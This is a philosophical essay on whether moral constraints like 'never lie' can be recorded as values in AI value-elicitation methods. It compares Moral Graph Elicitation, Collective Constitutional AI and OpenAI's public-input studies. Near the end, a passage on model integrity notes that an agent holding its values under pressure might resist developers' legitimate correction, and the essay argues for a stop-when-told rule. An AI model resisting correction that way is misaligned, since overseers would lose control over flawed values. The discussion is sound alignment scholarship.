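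Under the constraint, she rules out lying before she compares her options. A card that lists "falsehoods" among the things she notices fits either procedure, and also a third in which she gives falsehood some weight but lies when other considerations outweigh it.

Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, described the same feature in terms of reasons. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) he distinguished ordinary reasons for and against an action from exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. His example is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when making decisions about the boy's education. Sending the boy to an expensive school would mean that Colin has to stay in his job and give up writing a book. The book may be a strong reason against the school, but his promise gives him a reason to leave it out of this decision.

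Someone who won't lie often treats temptations to lie in this way. She can see that a lie would spare her an awkward evening, and that an awkward evening is bad, but she gives this no weight when deciding whether to lie. This explains how she can hold firmly to the rule while still seeing its disadvantages.

Raz only partly supports the objection, however. He held that a rule must be justified by further considerations, and Colin's promise plainly is, since it protects his son. An interviewer who follows Raz would therefore expect an answer when she asks for the reason behind a rule, but she would also know that the reason can't replace the rule. If Colin's card listed only his son's interests, it would leave out his promise to ignore his own interests, and that promise settles the decision when the two conflict.

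This exposes the weakest step in the numbered argument, the move from the definition to the conclusion that the whole commitment is a value. The definition covers criteria, and "Is this a lie?" qualifies as one. But "Then I won't say it, whatever the benefit" is a way of using a criterion, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't specify in their definition how people must use theirs. So the definition neither excludes the commitment nor fully describes it. It follows only that MGE's definition gives no ground for rejecting the prohibition, and calling the practice inconsistent is justified to that extent. Whether the card keeps the force of the "never" is a question about the card format.

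### What it takes to value something

A defender might answer that people can commit to something without valuing it, as they do with diets and repayment schedules. Whether this reply works depends on what valuing is, and Samuel Scheffler's essay "Valuing" is the most useful treatment of that question.

In his review of Scheffler's *Equality and Tradition*, Garthoff reports the central claim that valuing is a distinctive attitude, which we cannot reduce to wanting something or believing that it is valuable. Most people believe that many things are valuable that they don't themselves value, such as chess or early church music. On Scheffler's account, a person who values something believes it is valuable, is open to feeling various emotions about it, regards those emotions as merited, and tends to treat considerations connected with it as reasons for action.

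A committed truth-teller has all of these. She believes that truthfulness is worthwhile. She feels shame if she lies and anger when others lie to her, and thinks both feelings appropriate. She treats the falsity of a sentence as a reason not to say it. The man Kant imagines, who is indignant at the suspicion that he might not speak the truth, shows the emotional side of valuing. The dieter lacks most of this, and if a pill had the same effect, she would drop the diet without regret.

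Scheffler argues similarly in *Projects, Relationships, and Reasons* that part of valuing a relationship for its own sake is being disposed to see the other person's needs and interests as reasons that one would not otherwise have. By analogy, being disposed to treat "it would be a lie" as a decisive reason could be part of valuing truthfulness. If so, an interviewer who discards that disposition to reach the value would lose part of the value.

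Scheffler doesn't draw this conclusion, and his examples don't directly support it. As Garthoff summarises him, the three principal things people value are personal projects, relationships with others, and membership of groups. Prohibitions may be missing from this list because people experience them differently. Scheffler remarks elsewhere in the book that many moral and religious convictions seem to the people who hold them to be sources of authority, in a way that belonging to a culture does not. A woman who thinks lying is forbidden may feel bound by the prohibition as she would by a law, and find it odd to say she "values" it.

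Some people do feel bound by a rule without regarding it as a value, but that doesn't justify rejecting rules as answers. Suppose an MGE interviewer asks a participant what an AI system should consider, and she says that she is simply bound not to lie and that "value" is the wrong word. She has answered with an obligation. The interviewer can say that obligations are outside the scope of the exercise, but can't then claim that she really cares about something else.

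### One lie to prevent five

Anyone who claims to value not lying faces an awkward question about whether to tell one lie to prevent several. Suppose five salesmen are each about to lie to a customer, and a colleague can stop them all by telling them, falsely, that the manager is listening. If she thinks lies are bad, she should presumably want fewer of them, which is a reason to tell this one. But if she holds "never lie" as a constraint, she won't tell it.

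Nozick raised this puzzle against his own view, asking whether it is irrational to accept a constraint rather than minimise its violations. Scheffler pressed it harder in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), where he said he could find no satisfactory rationale for such constraints. Scheffler was therefore a leading sceptic about the constraint that the committed truth-teller accepts, even though his account of valuing fits her best.

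The puzzle matters for MGE because it suggests that what she calls a value isn't coherent. Either she cares about truthfulness, and should tell the lie that protects it, or she cares about something else, such as keeping her own record clean.

The standard answer is that people can respond to a value in more than one way. In the usual terms, which come from Philip Pettit, a person can promote a value, by bringing about as much of it as possible, or honour it, by exemplifying it in her own conduct. The puzzle assumes that everyone who values something must want to promote it. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, describes a view that leaves room for honouring. On this view, a duty that limits what people may do for the sake of the good still concerns the good, because it requires them to respect the good and not only produce it.

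Friendship is a familiar example of this pattern. A man who values friendship won't betray a friend to stop five betrayals among strangers, and we don't think him irrational for refusing. If he did betray his friend, we would conclude that he cared more about reducing the number of betrayals than about his friend. He also wouldn't betray a friend this year to make sure that he betrays fewer next year, which shows that he isn't trying to minimise even his own betrayals.

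Still, the word "honour" describes this response to truthfulness without explaining why anyone should have it. Korsgaard's reading of Kant supplies part of an explanation. Someone who tells another person the facts isn't responsible for what he does with them, but a liar makes the decision for her listener and so becomes responsible for the results. On this view, the colleague is responsible for how she treats the five salesmen, whom she would be managing with a falsehood, and not for the total number of lies in the shop. Garthoff reports that Scheffler, too, came to defend the significance of the ordinary distinction between doing something and allowing it, which makes the colleague's own lie morally different from the lies she fails to prevent.

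Moral philosophers still dispute whether this explanation succeeds, but the objection to MGE doesn't depend on its success. The interviewer's task is to find out what a participant values, and people can value things for which philosophers have failed to find a rationale.

The method's definition of a value and its interview question about rules fall on different sides of this distinction. Klingefjord and colleagues count a criterion as a value when it contains something the chooser "wants to uphold, honor, or cherish," which are almost exactly the verbs a defender of constraints would choose. But the interviewer asks what good thing a rule is there to "enable," and enabling is a form of promoting. A participant asked what her rule upholds could say truthfulness and then describe what she notices when she keeps it, but if asked what the rule enables, she has to name a result or say nothing.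 A small change of wording would bring the interview closer to the definition.

### The charge of rule worship

Many utilitarians would say that the participant has no good answer. In 1956, J. J. C. Smart criticized people who justify a rule by its good effects but insist on obeying it even when they know that breaking it would do more good. He thought this turned the rule into a kind of idol, and "rule worship" became the standard name for the fault. On this view, "never lie" is a useful summary of experience, and a thoughtful person drops it when she can see that it has failed.

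The charge is powerful against its original target. It would apply to Kant if his only argument were the one about contracts, since some lies don't damage contracts. But it assumes that the rule's authority comes from its effects. A woman who won't lie because lying treats the listener's reason as a tool hasn't forgotten what the rule was for. Beneficial lies treat the listener's reason that way too, so her objection still applies to them.

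The charge regains its force when a murderer is at the door, because refusing to lie then looks like admiring one's principles while a friend dies. Korsgaard agrees that it would be grotesque for the host to say that she had done her part by telling the truth. Korsgaard thinks the host may lie and probably should, because she has a duty to help her friend and owes it to herself not to let a murderer use her honesty as a resource.

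Korsgaard treats the ban on lying as more than a rule of thumb, even though she allows exceptions. She borrows a structure from the political philosopher John Rawls, who worked out principles for a just society and then asked separately what to do when circumstances make them unworkable. In daily life, the ban is part of an ideal to live up to. In the face of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and people may depart from it for that reason. Korsgaard prefers this to saying that rules give way when the consequences are "very bad," because that test doesn't specify how bad, which makes it easy to think that slightly bad consequences might be enough. Her account also explains why a decent person may regret a lie even when telling it was right.

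So a person can hold the commitment without worshipping it, and a participant who makes an exception for murderers hasn't thereby shown that her rule was a summary of benefits. Smart's charge also concerns whether people ought to be committed to rules, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues define values by what the person choosing finds good and regards as part of living well. A participant whom Smart would call a rule worshipper meets that definition as well as anyone. Participants who agree with Smart can express this in the stage of MGE where they judge which values are wiser, but their view is not a reason for the interviewer to leave the commitment out.

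### Integrity and respect for the listener

A milder objection is that the truth-teller has a value but misnames it. Perhaps nobody values a prohibition as such, and she really values her integrity, or respect for the people she talks to. The interviewer would then be right to ask what value underlies the rule.

Integrity is the less promising candidate. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that a person who always does whatever produces the best outcome can never say of some cruel or shabby act, as Korsgaard paraphrases him, "I am not that sort of person." Many people do talk about lying this way. But integrity means standing by one's commitments, so it depends on having a commitment in the first place. A woman whose card lists integrity but doesn't mention lying hasn't told anyone what she would refuse to do. The suggestion also misdescribes her attention, because when she refuses to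 deceive her sister, she is usually thinking much more about her sister and the truth than about her own character.

Respect for the listener is a much better candidate, and it is the one Korsgaard's account supports. An interviewer who drew it out would have learned something important and could write a good card about it, listing openings to give people the facts and moments when one is tempted to steer them. For some participants, that card may be exactly right.

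Respect for the listener's reason would be a different commitment, though, because it requires more than the rule does. Korsgaard points out that, on Kant's view, such respect counts against tidying up an anecdote, or placing a certain emphasis, to get the reaction one wants. Many people who would never lie do both without a qualm. In another way the card may require less, because respect comes in degrees, while a statement either is a lie or isn't.

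People also give reasons other than respect for the rule against lying. Kant gave at least three, which were the trust that contracts depend on, the liar's duty to himself, and the listener's standing as a rational being. Another person might say that God forbids it. If the true value always lay behind the rule, then Kant's true value changed from work to work while the ban stayed the same. It seems at least as natural to say that he was committed to the ban and kept looking for the best account of it. Many people without a philosophy are also surer that they shouldn't lie than they are of any explanation, and would give up the explanation first.

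This reply therefore works for participants who recognise the deeper value as what they meant and would change the rule if it conflicted with that value, but not for those who would keep the rule. An interviewer can distinguish the two groups by asking whether they would give up the rule or the value, though the published interview strategies do not include this question.

### Whether the method is neutral about final justifications

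The last step of MGE, in which participants judge one value wiser than another, raises a separate difficulty for people like Kant. Klingefjord and colleagues defined wisdom so that these judgments need no ultimate justification, such as Kant's categorical imperative or a rule to maximise pleasure.

The definition is neutral in one way, since it doesn't rule out a categorical imperative and treats Kantians and people who think we should maximise pleasure alike. Someone who believes in a final justification can still take part and vote as she sees fit. There is also a good practical case for leaving the foundations of ethics aside, because a public process that had to settle them first would never begin.

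Clarifying a value and balancing it with others are both gains in wisdom, but they affect a constraint very differently. A person who holds a rule against lying can clarify it by learning what counts as a lie, or why a surprise party isn't one. Kant accepted that people may need intermediate principles to apply a strict principle to actual cases, but insisted that these only define its application more closely and never create exceptions.

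Balancing is a much poorer fit for someone who holds a value as a constraint. Klingefjord and colleagues illustrate balancing with a value that shows when it makes sense to put honesty ahead of tact. That is progress for a person who weighs the two, but telling someone who holds honesty as a constraint when to put tact first means telling her to give up the constraint. She will regard this as a loss, though the definition invites other participants to count it as a gain in wisdom.

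In principle, a person could also move in the opposite direction. Suppose a man who used to weigh each lie on its merits comes to think that the weighing was itself the problem, stops doing it, and finds that he no longer needs his old value. By the definition, he may have become wiser. The stories that participants judge could include such a change if a values card could record his new position.

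The graph also works against such a person by tying each judgment of wisdom to a particular context. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as a safeguard, because it makes a model less likely to push any single value too hard or make it universal. The worry makes sense for goals, since a model that pursued curiosity or discipline in every conversation would be a nuisance or worse. But a side constraint is not something a model pursues, and a model that tells no lies cannot follow the constraint against lying any further. A prohibition can be too broad, as "The AI should not give advice" would be, but that is a fault in its content. If a person thinks that lying is wrong everywhere, a method that records her view one context at a time leaves out her belief that the prohibition applies in all of them.

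## The case for collecting rules as a separate kind of input

Someone can accept the Meaning Alignment Institute's definition of a value and still want the participant's rule on record. On this view, "never lie" is a rule and honesty is a value, and an AI system needs to know about both because it has to respect people's rules as well as serve what they care about. The interviewer writes down the rule, asks why the participant holds it, and records the answer separately, without having to settle whether the participant's commitment to the rule is itself a value.

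Collecting rules separately would ease much of the dispute, but it could let in the slogans, contradictions and vague wishes that MGE was designed to keep out. Somebody would also have to decide what the system does when a rule and a value conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked the public for something close to rules, using nearly opposite methods.

### A public asked for rules

Collective Constitutional AI, the Pol.is project that Klingefjord and colleagues used as their comparison, took rules more or less as people stated them. For the original run, the researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). In the instructions, they told participants that the exercise would produce rules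 for a chatbot, asked for principles, and explained that they wanted the AI to behave in line with the public's values, without distinguishing between the three terms.

Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers supplied 21 starting examples because people in the pilot runs had been unsure what to write. Some examples asked for a quality, such as being as helpful as possible, and others were prohibitions, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Moderators then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything that a written principle could not achieve, which left 275 statements. For example, they dropped "The AI should report illegal activity" because a written constitution can't give a chatbot the means to report anyone.

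To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a measure that rewards agreement across opposing camps. Software sorted the voters into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. The score of a statement s is

GAC(s) = P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

where GAC stands for group-aware consensus and each P is the estimated chance that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. A statement with 95% support in one group and 40% in the other scores only 0.38, while 85% support in both gives about 0.72. The cut-off came out at 0.723. There was nothing special about that number: the researchers took statements from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic's own staff had written.

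The measure protects each camp from rules that only the other camp wants, but it also removes the rules people argue about. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, gives two statements that were excluded for lack of consensus. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and the other put personal responsibility and liberty ahead of collective welfare. Either would have told the model which consideration to put first. Huang and colleagues concede that they left trade-offs between principles to the model and that such choices need more human input, though some participants had tried to give that input in statements that fell below the cut-off.

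### From "never" to "least"

The researchers had to convert the surviving statements into a form that could train a model, and prohibitions changed most. In Constitutional AI, a grading model compares two responses to the same message and decides which better fits a given principle, so Anthropic's principles usually take the form "Choose the response that is more X". The researchers had invited the public to write "The AI should not do X" because that felt more natural, so they had to reword the statements by hand.

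One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", and the moderators expanded it to "The AI should never sexually harass users". The nearest of the 75 principles in Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) is to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users". This replaces a ban with a comparison between responses, based on how users might see them rather than on whether they harass users. The ban on saying racist or sexist things was also merged with two similar statements into a principle that calls for the response that does this least. In total, 28 of the 75 principles call for less or least of something.

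Training on such a principle pushes a model away from harassment, because the milder response is preferred in every comparison. But the principle can't be used to reject both responses. It also has no priority over the other 74, so a model could learn to accept a little of what a participant had forbidden in exchange for a lot of something else. In Nozick's terms, the researchers recorded the participant's side constraint as a goal.

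The format doesn't make this inevitable. Two of the 75 principles, on self-harm and on unlawful acts, add a second sentence that begins "Do NOT choose", and Anthropic's own constitution does the same. Anthropic also considered quoting each public statement unchanged and asking for the response most consistent with it. That would have kept the participants' wording, though the grader would still have compared two responses by degree. The researchers rejected the idea because it departed from a style of constitution they knew worked.

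Asking for rules does not guarantee that a developer will train on them. MGE turns "never lie" into a list of things to notice, and Collective Constitutional AI turned similar statements into comparisons of degree. Collective Constitutional AI stayed much closer to participants' words, but they had no chance to approve the translation, whereas MGE participants approve their cards.

### The complaint about mixed statements

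Klingefjord and colleagues' complaint that the Pol.is statements are a vague jumble rests partly on a mistaken example. They list "The AI should not give advice" among the statements that the project put forward as shared values, but Anthropic cites a nearly identical statement as one it left out because too few participants agreed with it. Being fun, another of their examples, does not appear in any of the 75 principles either.

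The complaint still holds after the correction, because the final list is vague even without those two. It includes requests for the response with "the most good qualities", the most "worthwhile" response and the most "acceptable" one. A grading model can follow these only by using its own standard for a good answer.

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that if developers are to train models on values, people must be able to understand those values, judge a model's behaviour by them, and combine or reconcile them. "Never lie" does well on the first two criteria, and far better than "be worthwhile", which is more a compliment than a rule. It does less well on the third, because two people with opposed prohibitions can't both have their way. That is a reason to think hard about how to combine rules, but it doesn't support the idea that rules are the wrong kind of input.

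Pol.is participants were asked for rules, yet over half of the resulting principles encourage a desirable quality, such as friendliness, while Anthropic's in-house list focuses more on what to avoid. MGE participants are asked for considerations but, according to Klingefjord and colleagues, tend to offer rules. The wording of the opening question evidently doesn't ensure that people give the kind of answer requested, so someone has to sort the answers afterwards. Collecting prohibitions and qualities separately would have made the Pol.is list much easier to use.

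Klingefjord has come close to granting this in online comments. He writes that a word like "honesty" is too loose because "one person may think honesty is never lying" while others mean something different by it. He concludes that values need a tighter "type system", the programming term for a scheme that classifies data by kind. The analogy is good, but type systems normally have several types, so a program can store dates as dates instead of converting them all to numbers and discarding the originals. The person who thinks honesty is never lying has stated a definite rule, and Klingefjord's system has no type for it.

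### Rules inferred from judgements

OpenAI asked people about cases instead. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants read messages to a chatbot rather than the Spec. Each saw between 5 and 20 messages, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four responses to each message, explained their choices, scored lists of criteria that OpenAI had prepared, and wrote criteria of their own.

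OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses by applying the Spec. The model agreed with participants about 80% of the time, with high agreement on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the 80% figure depends partly on the ranking model, because the Spec leaves room for interpretation and earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model read it.

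Rules came in only at the next stage, through two procedures. In one, a model studied the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher caught things the automated procedure missed, such as that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals but not others. It did not take the final wording back to the participants, and it lists this as a limitation of the study.

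In this procedure, which reverses MGE, a person judges cases and the company looks for the rule that would explain her judgements. Both methods produce a text that she did not write. She might well prefer the inferred rule, since many people judge cases more confidently than they state principles.

Ranking, though, is a poor way to record a prohibition. If all four responses contain a small falsehood, a participant who objects to any falsehood still has to rank one of them first, and she can express her refusal only in her explanation or her criteria. OpenAI also notes that participants judged differences in isolation, without weighing one principle against another. A constraint mainly affects people's choices when following it means giving up something valuable, so a study without trade-offs will have trouble distinguishing a person who would never accept a lie from one who mildly dislikes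 lies.

Such an exercise is also limited in what it can change. OpenAI arranges instructions in a hierarchy, with its own platform-level instructions at the top, and says that public proposals are less likely to succeed the higher up they apply. The public therefore has the least chance of changing the rules that bind a model most firmly. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI had mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules as well as model behaviour. These studies came closer to collecting rules directly, because participants who see a rule's wording can reject it.

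### Norms as a second thing to understand

The most developed argument for treating rules and values separately comes from people connected to the Institute. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues argue that AI systems should explicitly represent values, shared norms, and how the two are related.

They don't reduce norms to something more basic, because people who follow a norm often aren't pursuing a benefit of their own. An audience claps because clapping is how one expresses appreciation at a performance, and a model that explains the applause by each person's private taste for clapping is wrong. Many people vote, or decline to free-ride, because they ask what would happen if everyone reasoned as they do. Others ask what someone in their position ought to do, as a nurse or a referee might. Asking what a role requires matters more as AI systems take over roles that people used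 to fill. Edelman and colleagues mention drivers, remote workers and moderators, and worry that an agent unaware of the informal understandings that come with such a role will gradually destroy those understandings.

They describe the form of a norm only briefly, in an appendix, but it is the form a defender of "never lie" would want. Norms can work as constraints or filters on an agent's plans. The agent works out what it would like to do, checks whether the plan meets the conditions that any acceptable action must satisfy, and changes the plan if it doesn't. A norm of this kind has a clear line between complying and violating, which a values card lacks.

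It is harder for a rule to qualify for the store of norms. Edelman and colleagues suggest several features that might distinguish a norm from other rules: a community practises or accepts it, it helps people cooperate in some real setting, or it comes from a legitimate process. They want the system to learn norms through some connection with what people actually do, to exclude mere trends and sentences too coarse to guide anyone. In the method they cite as an example, by Ninell Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, agents learn norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires don't explain. An agent that sees people queue at a bus stop, though each would plainly like to board first, can infer a rule against pushing in. Other researchers have agents learn from the penalties a group imposes on offenders.

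Edelman and colleagues give a good reason to collect rules separately and a format for them, but their paper does not yet offer a procedure for getting rules from the people who hold them. Their interview case study, MGE, collects only values. They list as an open question how to turn norms written in ordinary language into structures that an AI system can reason about and reliably obey, and they describe work on structured models of value as still mostly theoretical.

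### A rule that one person keeps

Suppose a participant refuses to tell even small social lies, though her friends and relatives tell them freely. Her rule is not shared, so it is not a norm as Edelman and colleagues define one. An agent that learned from the behaviour around her would conclude that white lies are permitted, perhaps even expected, and that her refusal is slightly rude. To count as a value, her rule would have to be written in the card format as a criterion she attends to, which would weaken it. Pacifists in a country at war are in the same position, as is the only vegetarian in a family.

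Values are meant for understanding what would make a person's life go well, and norms for getting along with a group. Her rule fits neither category because it is hers alone and mostly concerns other people.

Filing her rule as a norm anyway would let other people change it, which she might not expect. According to Edelman and colleagues, a value improves when a person corrects an error or omission in it, judged from her own point of view, while a norm improves when it lets a group reliably reach better results. If "never lie" is filed as a value, only she can revise it. If it is filed as a norm, a group could amend it to allow white lies on the ground that everyone would get on better, and she would have no special standing to object.

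A remark in the same paper suggests a different solution. Edelman and colleagues propose that AI agents make commitments to each other based on values when they negotiate, because values carry information about the outcomes an agent cares about and also about "the norms they will follow in a wide variety of contingencies". If values include rules in this way, there is no need for a second box for rules, since a full record of someone's honesty would state both what she looks for and what she won't do. This is difficult to reconcile with the sharp definition of a value in MGE, and Edelman and colleagues don't try to do so.

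Rules are simpler to handle when they apply to the AI rather than to the participant. "The AI should never lie to me" proposes a norm for a role, and because the role is new, nobody needs to have practised the norm already. People could vote on it, as they did on the Pol.is statements. But a process would have to find out whether the participant means a rule for herself or for the chatbot. MGE is well suited to eliciting both, but it records neither as a rule.

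### What developers write down

The companies' published documents already mix values and rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as covering "both background values and explicit, legible rules", with a process for changing individual items. Anthropic's terminology is looser. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2023), which announced the first constitution for its model, presented a list of instructions for choosing between responses as a way of giving a model explicit values. Anthropic replaced that constitution in January 2026.

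According to the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Model Integrity and Character*, OpenAI has committed itself to compliance, with a long list of binary rules, whereas Anthropic's new 84-page constitution describes a character. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which says its Model Spec also contains background values. The Institute adds that Anthropic's document doesn't list rules and that its detailed account of honesty resembles an attentional policy.

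The account of honesty that the Institute quotes has seven parts, and several describe things to attend to. A forthright model offers information the user would probably want, and a calibrated one holds beliefs with a confidence that fits the evidence. But under the heading "Truthful", the model "only sincerely asserts things it believes to be true", and under "Non-deceptive" it "never tries to create false impressions of itself or the world". Both are broad prohibitions. Together they rule out more than "never lie" does, since a person can create a false impression without asserting anything false. The word "sincerely" allows a model to write a villain's lines in a play, but it makes no exception for useful lies.

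So the text the Institute presents as a better way to specify a value contains rules. It describes honesty under one heading, as a set of things to look for and a few things never to do. A values card could do the same. A participant whose honesty consists largely of refusals could list each refusal on her card alongside what she notices.

### Integrity and compliance

The Institute argues against collecting rules on the grounds that they produce the wrong kind of agent. Instead of compliance, it argues for what it calls model integrity, meaning that a model acts consistently from values that people can inspect. Its main historical example is Vasily Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine that was under attack from American depth charges in October 1962. The captain wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo, which required three officers to agree, and Arkhipov refused. The contrasting example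 is Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to their deaths and defended himself by saying that he had followed orders.

Both cases are arguments against a person or machine whose only commitment is to obey, not against prohibitions. Eichmann's excuse was obedience, and a man who kept the rule "never help to kill innocent people" would have refused the work. On the submarine, the requirement that three officers agree was itself a rule, and without it Arkhipov's refusal would have been only one man's opinion.

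A better example is an AI agent that discovers a mistake in its favour while negotiating a contract. An agent that only follows rules may exploit the mistake, since its instructions don't mention it. One could add "don't exploit mistakes", but the Institute points out that the next unforeseen situation will need another rule. No list of rules is ever complete, but the rules on it can still be useful. "Rules aren't bad", the Institute writes, and they have a place as a readable minimum safeguard against harm.

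The Institute explains integrity using the work of the philosopher J. David Velleman and the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A calculating player cooperates only if the game will repeat or somebody is watching, while a player with integrity cooperates because betrayal isn't something she does. She is very much like someone who holds a constraint, since she has settled the matter in advance and doesn't reopen it when the payoffs change. If integrity makes an agent trustworthy, then a person's fixed refusals are among the most useful things an interviewer could learn about her.

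Integrity also carries a risk that rules help to reduce. An agent that holds to its values under pressure will do so even when the pressure comes from the people responsible for it and they are right. This is a problem if the values differ from what developers intended, and developers may get them slightly wrong. The Institute acknowledges that integrity, which Velleman treats as a matter of coherence, doesn't guarantee good values. A rule that the agent must stop when told to is crude, but it works even if the agent's values are flawed. The Institute would reply that pure obedience leaves the agent as good or as bad as whoever gives the orders. A developer who takes both worries seriously will want values and some rules that don't depend on them.

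Rules are also easier to dispute. The Institute quotes Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, who likes that the Model Spec has an update process and a log of every change. If a model misbehaves, people can find the rule responsible and argue about it. The Institute agrees that this is easy with rules, and asks how anyone would contest a character or trace a mistake to the value that produced it. It proposes structured values, such as those in a moral graph. Until such a method works at scale, a participant who wants to check whether a company listened to her will find it much easier to look for a rule she proposed than for a value.

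### Training on rules and training on reasons

If models that learn the reason behind a rule behave better in new situations than models that learn only the rule, developers could collect rules and still train mainly on reasons. Testing whether they do requires comparing two models trained in the same way on the same subject, one with rules alone and the other with reasons.

Huang and colleagues had the controls but varied whose principles they used. They trained one model on the 75 public principles and another on Anthropic's own constitution, with the same data, settings and number of training steps, so any difference had to come from the text. The two models scored 72.3% and 72.4% on a general knowledge test, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Human raters made 500 comparisons for each pair of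 models, which showed no significant difference in helpfulness. The model trained on Anthropic's text scored 22 points higher for harmlessness on a chess-style rating, a gap Huang and colleagues call only just significant.

Both texts were lists of short instructions to choose one response over another, given without reasons. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the effect of who writes the principles, but not about whether reasons help. It also didn't measure how well either model followed its principles, which the researchers leave to future work, though they do give examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained at length why scientists think it was real, while the other declined to answer. But the public's model also refused more often to give opinions on political questions. Huang and colleagues attribute both behaviors to the public's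 emphasis on objectivity. If they are right, one unexplained principle made a model more forthcoming on one kind of question and less so on another, and the people who voted for it may have wanted only one of these effects.

Edelman and colleagues would go further than attaching a reason to each rule. They suggest training models on the steps of their moral reasoning as well as on their final answers, and using formal theories of how people justify norms and values to check the steps. For most rules, a test of this would be fairly easy to score, because the rule and its reason lead to the same answer nearly everywhere. Where they differ, as with the ban on slurs that also applied to people reclaiming them, most judges would favor the reason. "Never lie" would be harder to score, because a model that had learned that honesty serves trust would eventually meet a case in which a lie served trust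 better. The researchers would have to decide before running the test whether telling that lie was a success or a failure.

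## Whether every rule serves some further good

Researchers could run such a test only on rules that come with a reason a model can learn. MGE's interviewer similarly relies on rules having a purpose when it asks what good thing a rule is there to enable. The Meaning Alignment Institute concedes that this assumption sometimes fails. Whether it does depends less on a rule's wording than on how people hold the rule.

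It is also easy to confuse why a rule is good with why someone follows it. Suppose a small girl washes her hands before dinner because her father insists. The rule is a good one because it prevents infection, but that isn't why she follows it. If she has heard about germs at school, she may give them as the reason when a visitor asks. Her answer would be true of the rule, but the visitor would be wrong to conclude that she cares about hygiene.

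Klingefjord and colleagues need to know what moves people, because a values card lists what a person attends to when she chooses. But the interviewer's question, taken literally, is about what the rule is for. To find out when what moves a person is the same as what her rule is for, one can ask what an honest answer to the interviewer would be for each kind of rule, whether that answer could replace the rule, and whether the person who holds the rule could accept the replacement.

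### Rules of thumb

A woman might have a rule never to answer an angry email on the day it arrives. If an interviewer asks what good the rule enables, she can reply at once that she writes better answers when she has calmed down. That is why she made the rule and why she still keeps it.

Her rule fits what Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, called the summary view. He described it from the standpoint of a utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do overall. People decide similar cases on their merits, notice that they keep reaching the same decision, and turn it into a rule to save time. They would need no rules if they could judge every case quickly and without error. Since the decisions came first, anyone may ask whether the rule gives the right result in a new case, and set it aside if it doesn't.

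One of Rawls's examples is a rule about truthfulness. A fatally ill man asks what his illness is, and the person he asks decides that not telling him would do more good. After a few such cases, she adopts a rule against telling dying people what illness they have.

People can follow the reason behind a rule of thumb instead of the rule itself and lose little. If an angry email needed only a corrected invoice, the woman could reply the same afternoon, and she would probably agree that she had meant this all along. She might object that she would have to apply the reason while angry, when her judgment is worst. John Austin, a nineteenth-century legal philosopher whom Rawls quotes, defended rules partly because a calculation made "on the spur of the occasion" would probably go wrong.

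The interviewer's question suits these rules so well that people may come to understand all rules the same way. Rawls thought that moral philosophers had often done this and had misunderstood promises and punishment as a result.

### Rules that make up a practice

A person can run across an empty field and slide into a bag, but that counts as stealing a base only under the rules of baseball. Rawls calls an activity like baseball a practice. The rules of a practice define it rather than summarize past decisions. If a batter asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole this time, the other players will assume he is joking.

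Promising is a practice too. Nobody could have learned from experience that keeping promises usually turns out best, because there would have been no promises to observe unless people already understood that one keeps them. Suppose a man has promised to help his neighbour move house on Saturday. That morning he hears that a food bank is short of volunteers, and works out that he would do slightly more good there. In Rawls's view, he may not decide by comparing how much good each choice would do, because he gave up the right to do so when he promised, which allowed his neighbour to make plans.

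The man could give two honest answers about his rule, and Rawls explains the difference with a father and son. When the boy asks why J went to jail yesterday, his father replies that J robbed a bank and a court found him guilty. When the boy asks why people put other people in jail, his father says it protects good people from bad ones. A judge answers the first question by looking back at what J did, while a legislator answers the second by looking ahead to the benefits of jails. In the same way, the man helps his neighbour because he promised, and people have the practice of promising because it lets them plan together.

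MGE's interviewer asks what good a rule serves, which is a legislator's question. A participant can answer it truthfully, and her answer is useful. But the interviewer then records it on a card that describes what she attends to when she acts. When she acts as a promisor, she attends to what she promised and to whom. Rawls points out that someone who questions the rules of a practice takes on a different role, that of a reformer. So the card lists a reformer's concerns as if they were a promisor's.

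"Helping people plan together" would also be a poor replacement for "keep your promises". Rawls considers a similar replacement for punishment, an imagined institution called "telishment", in which officials may condemn an innocent man when they think it best for society and there is a wave of similar crimes. The officials aim directly at the good that punishment serves and drop the rule that courts punish only the guilty. Rawls asks how anyone could keep these officials in check, and adds that people would not know whether a convict was guilty or whether the same thing might happen to them. He concludes that the institution would almost certainly serve no useful purpose.

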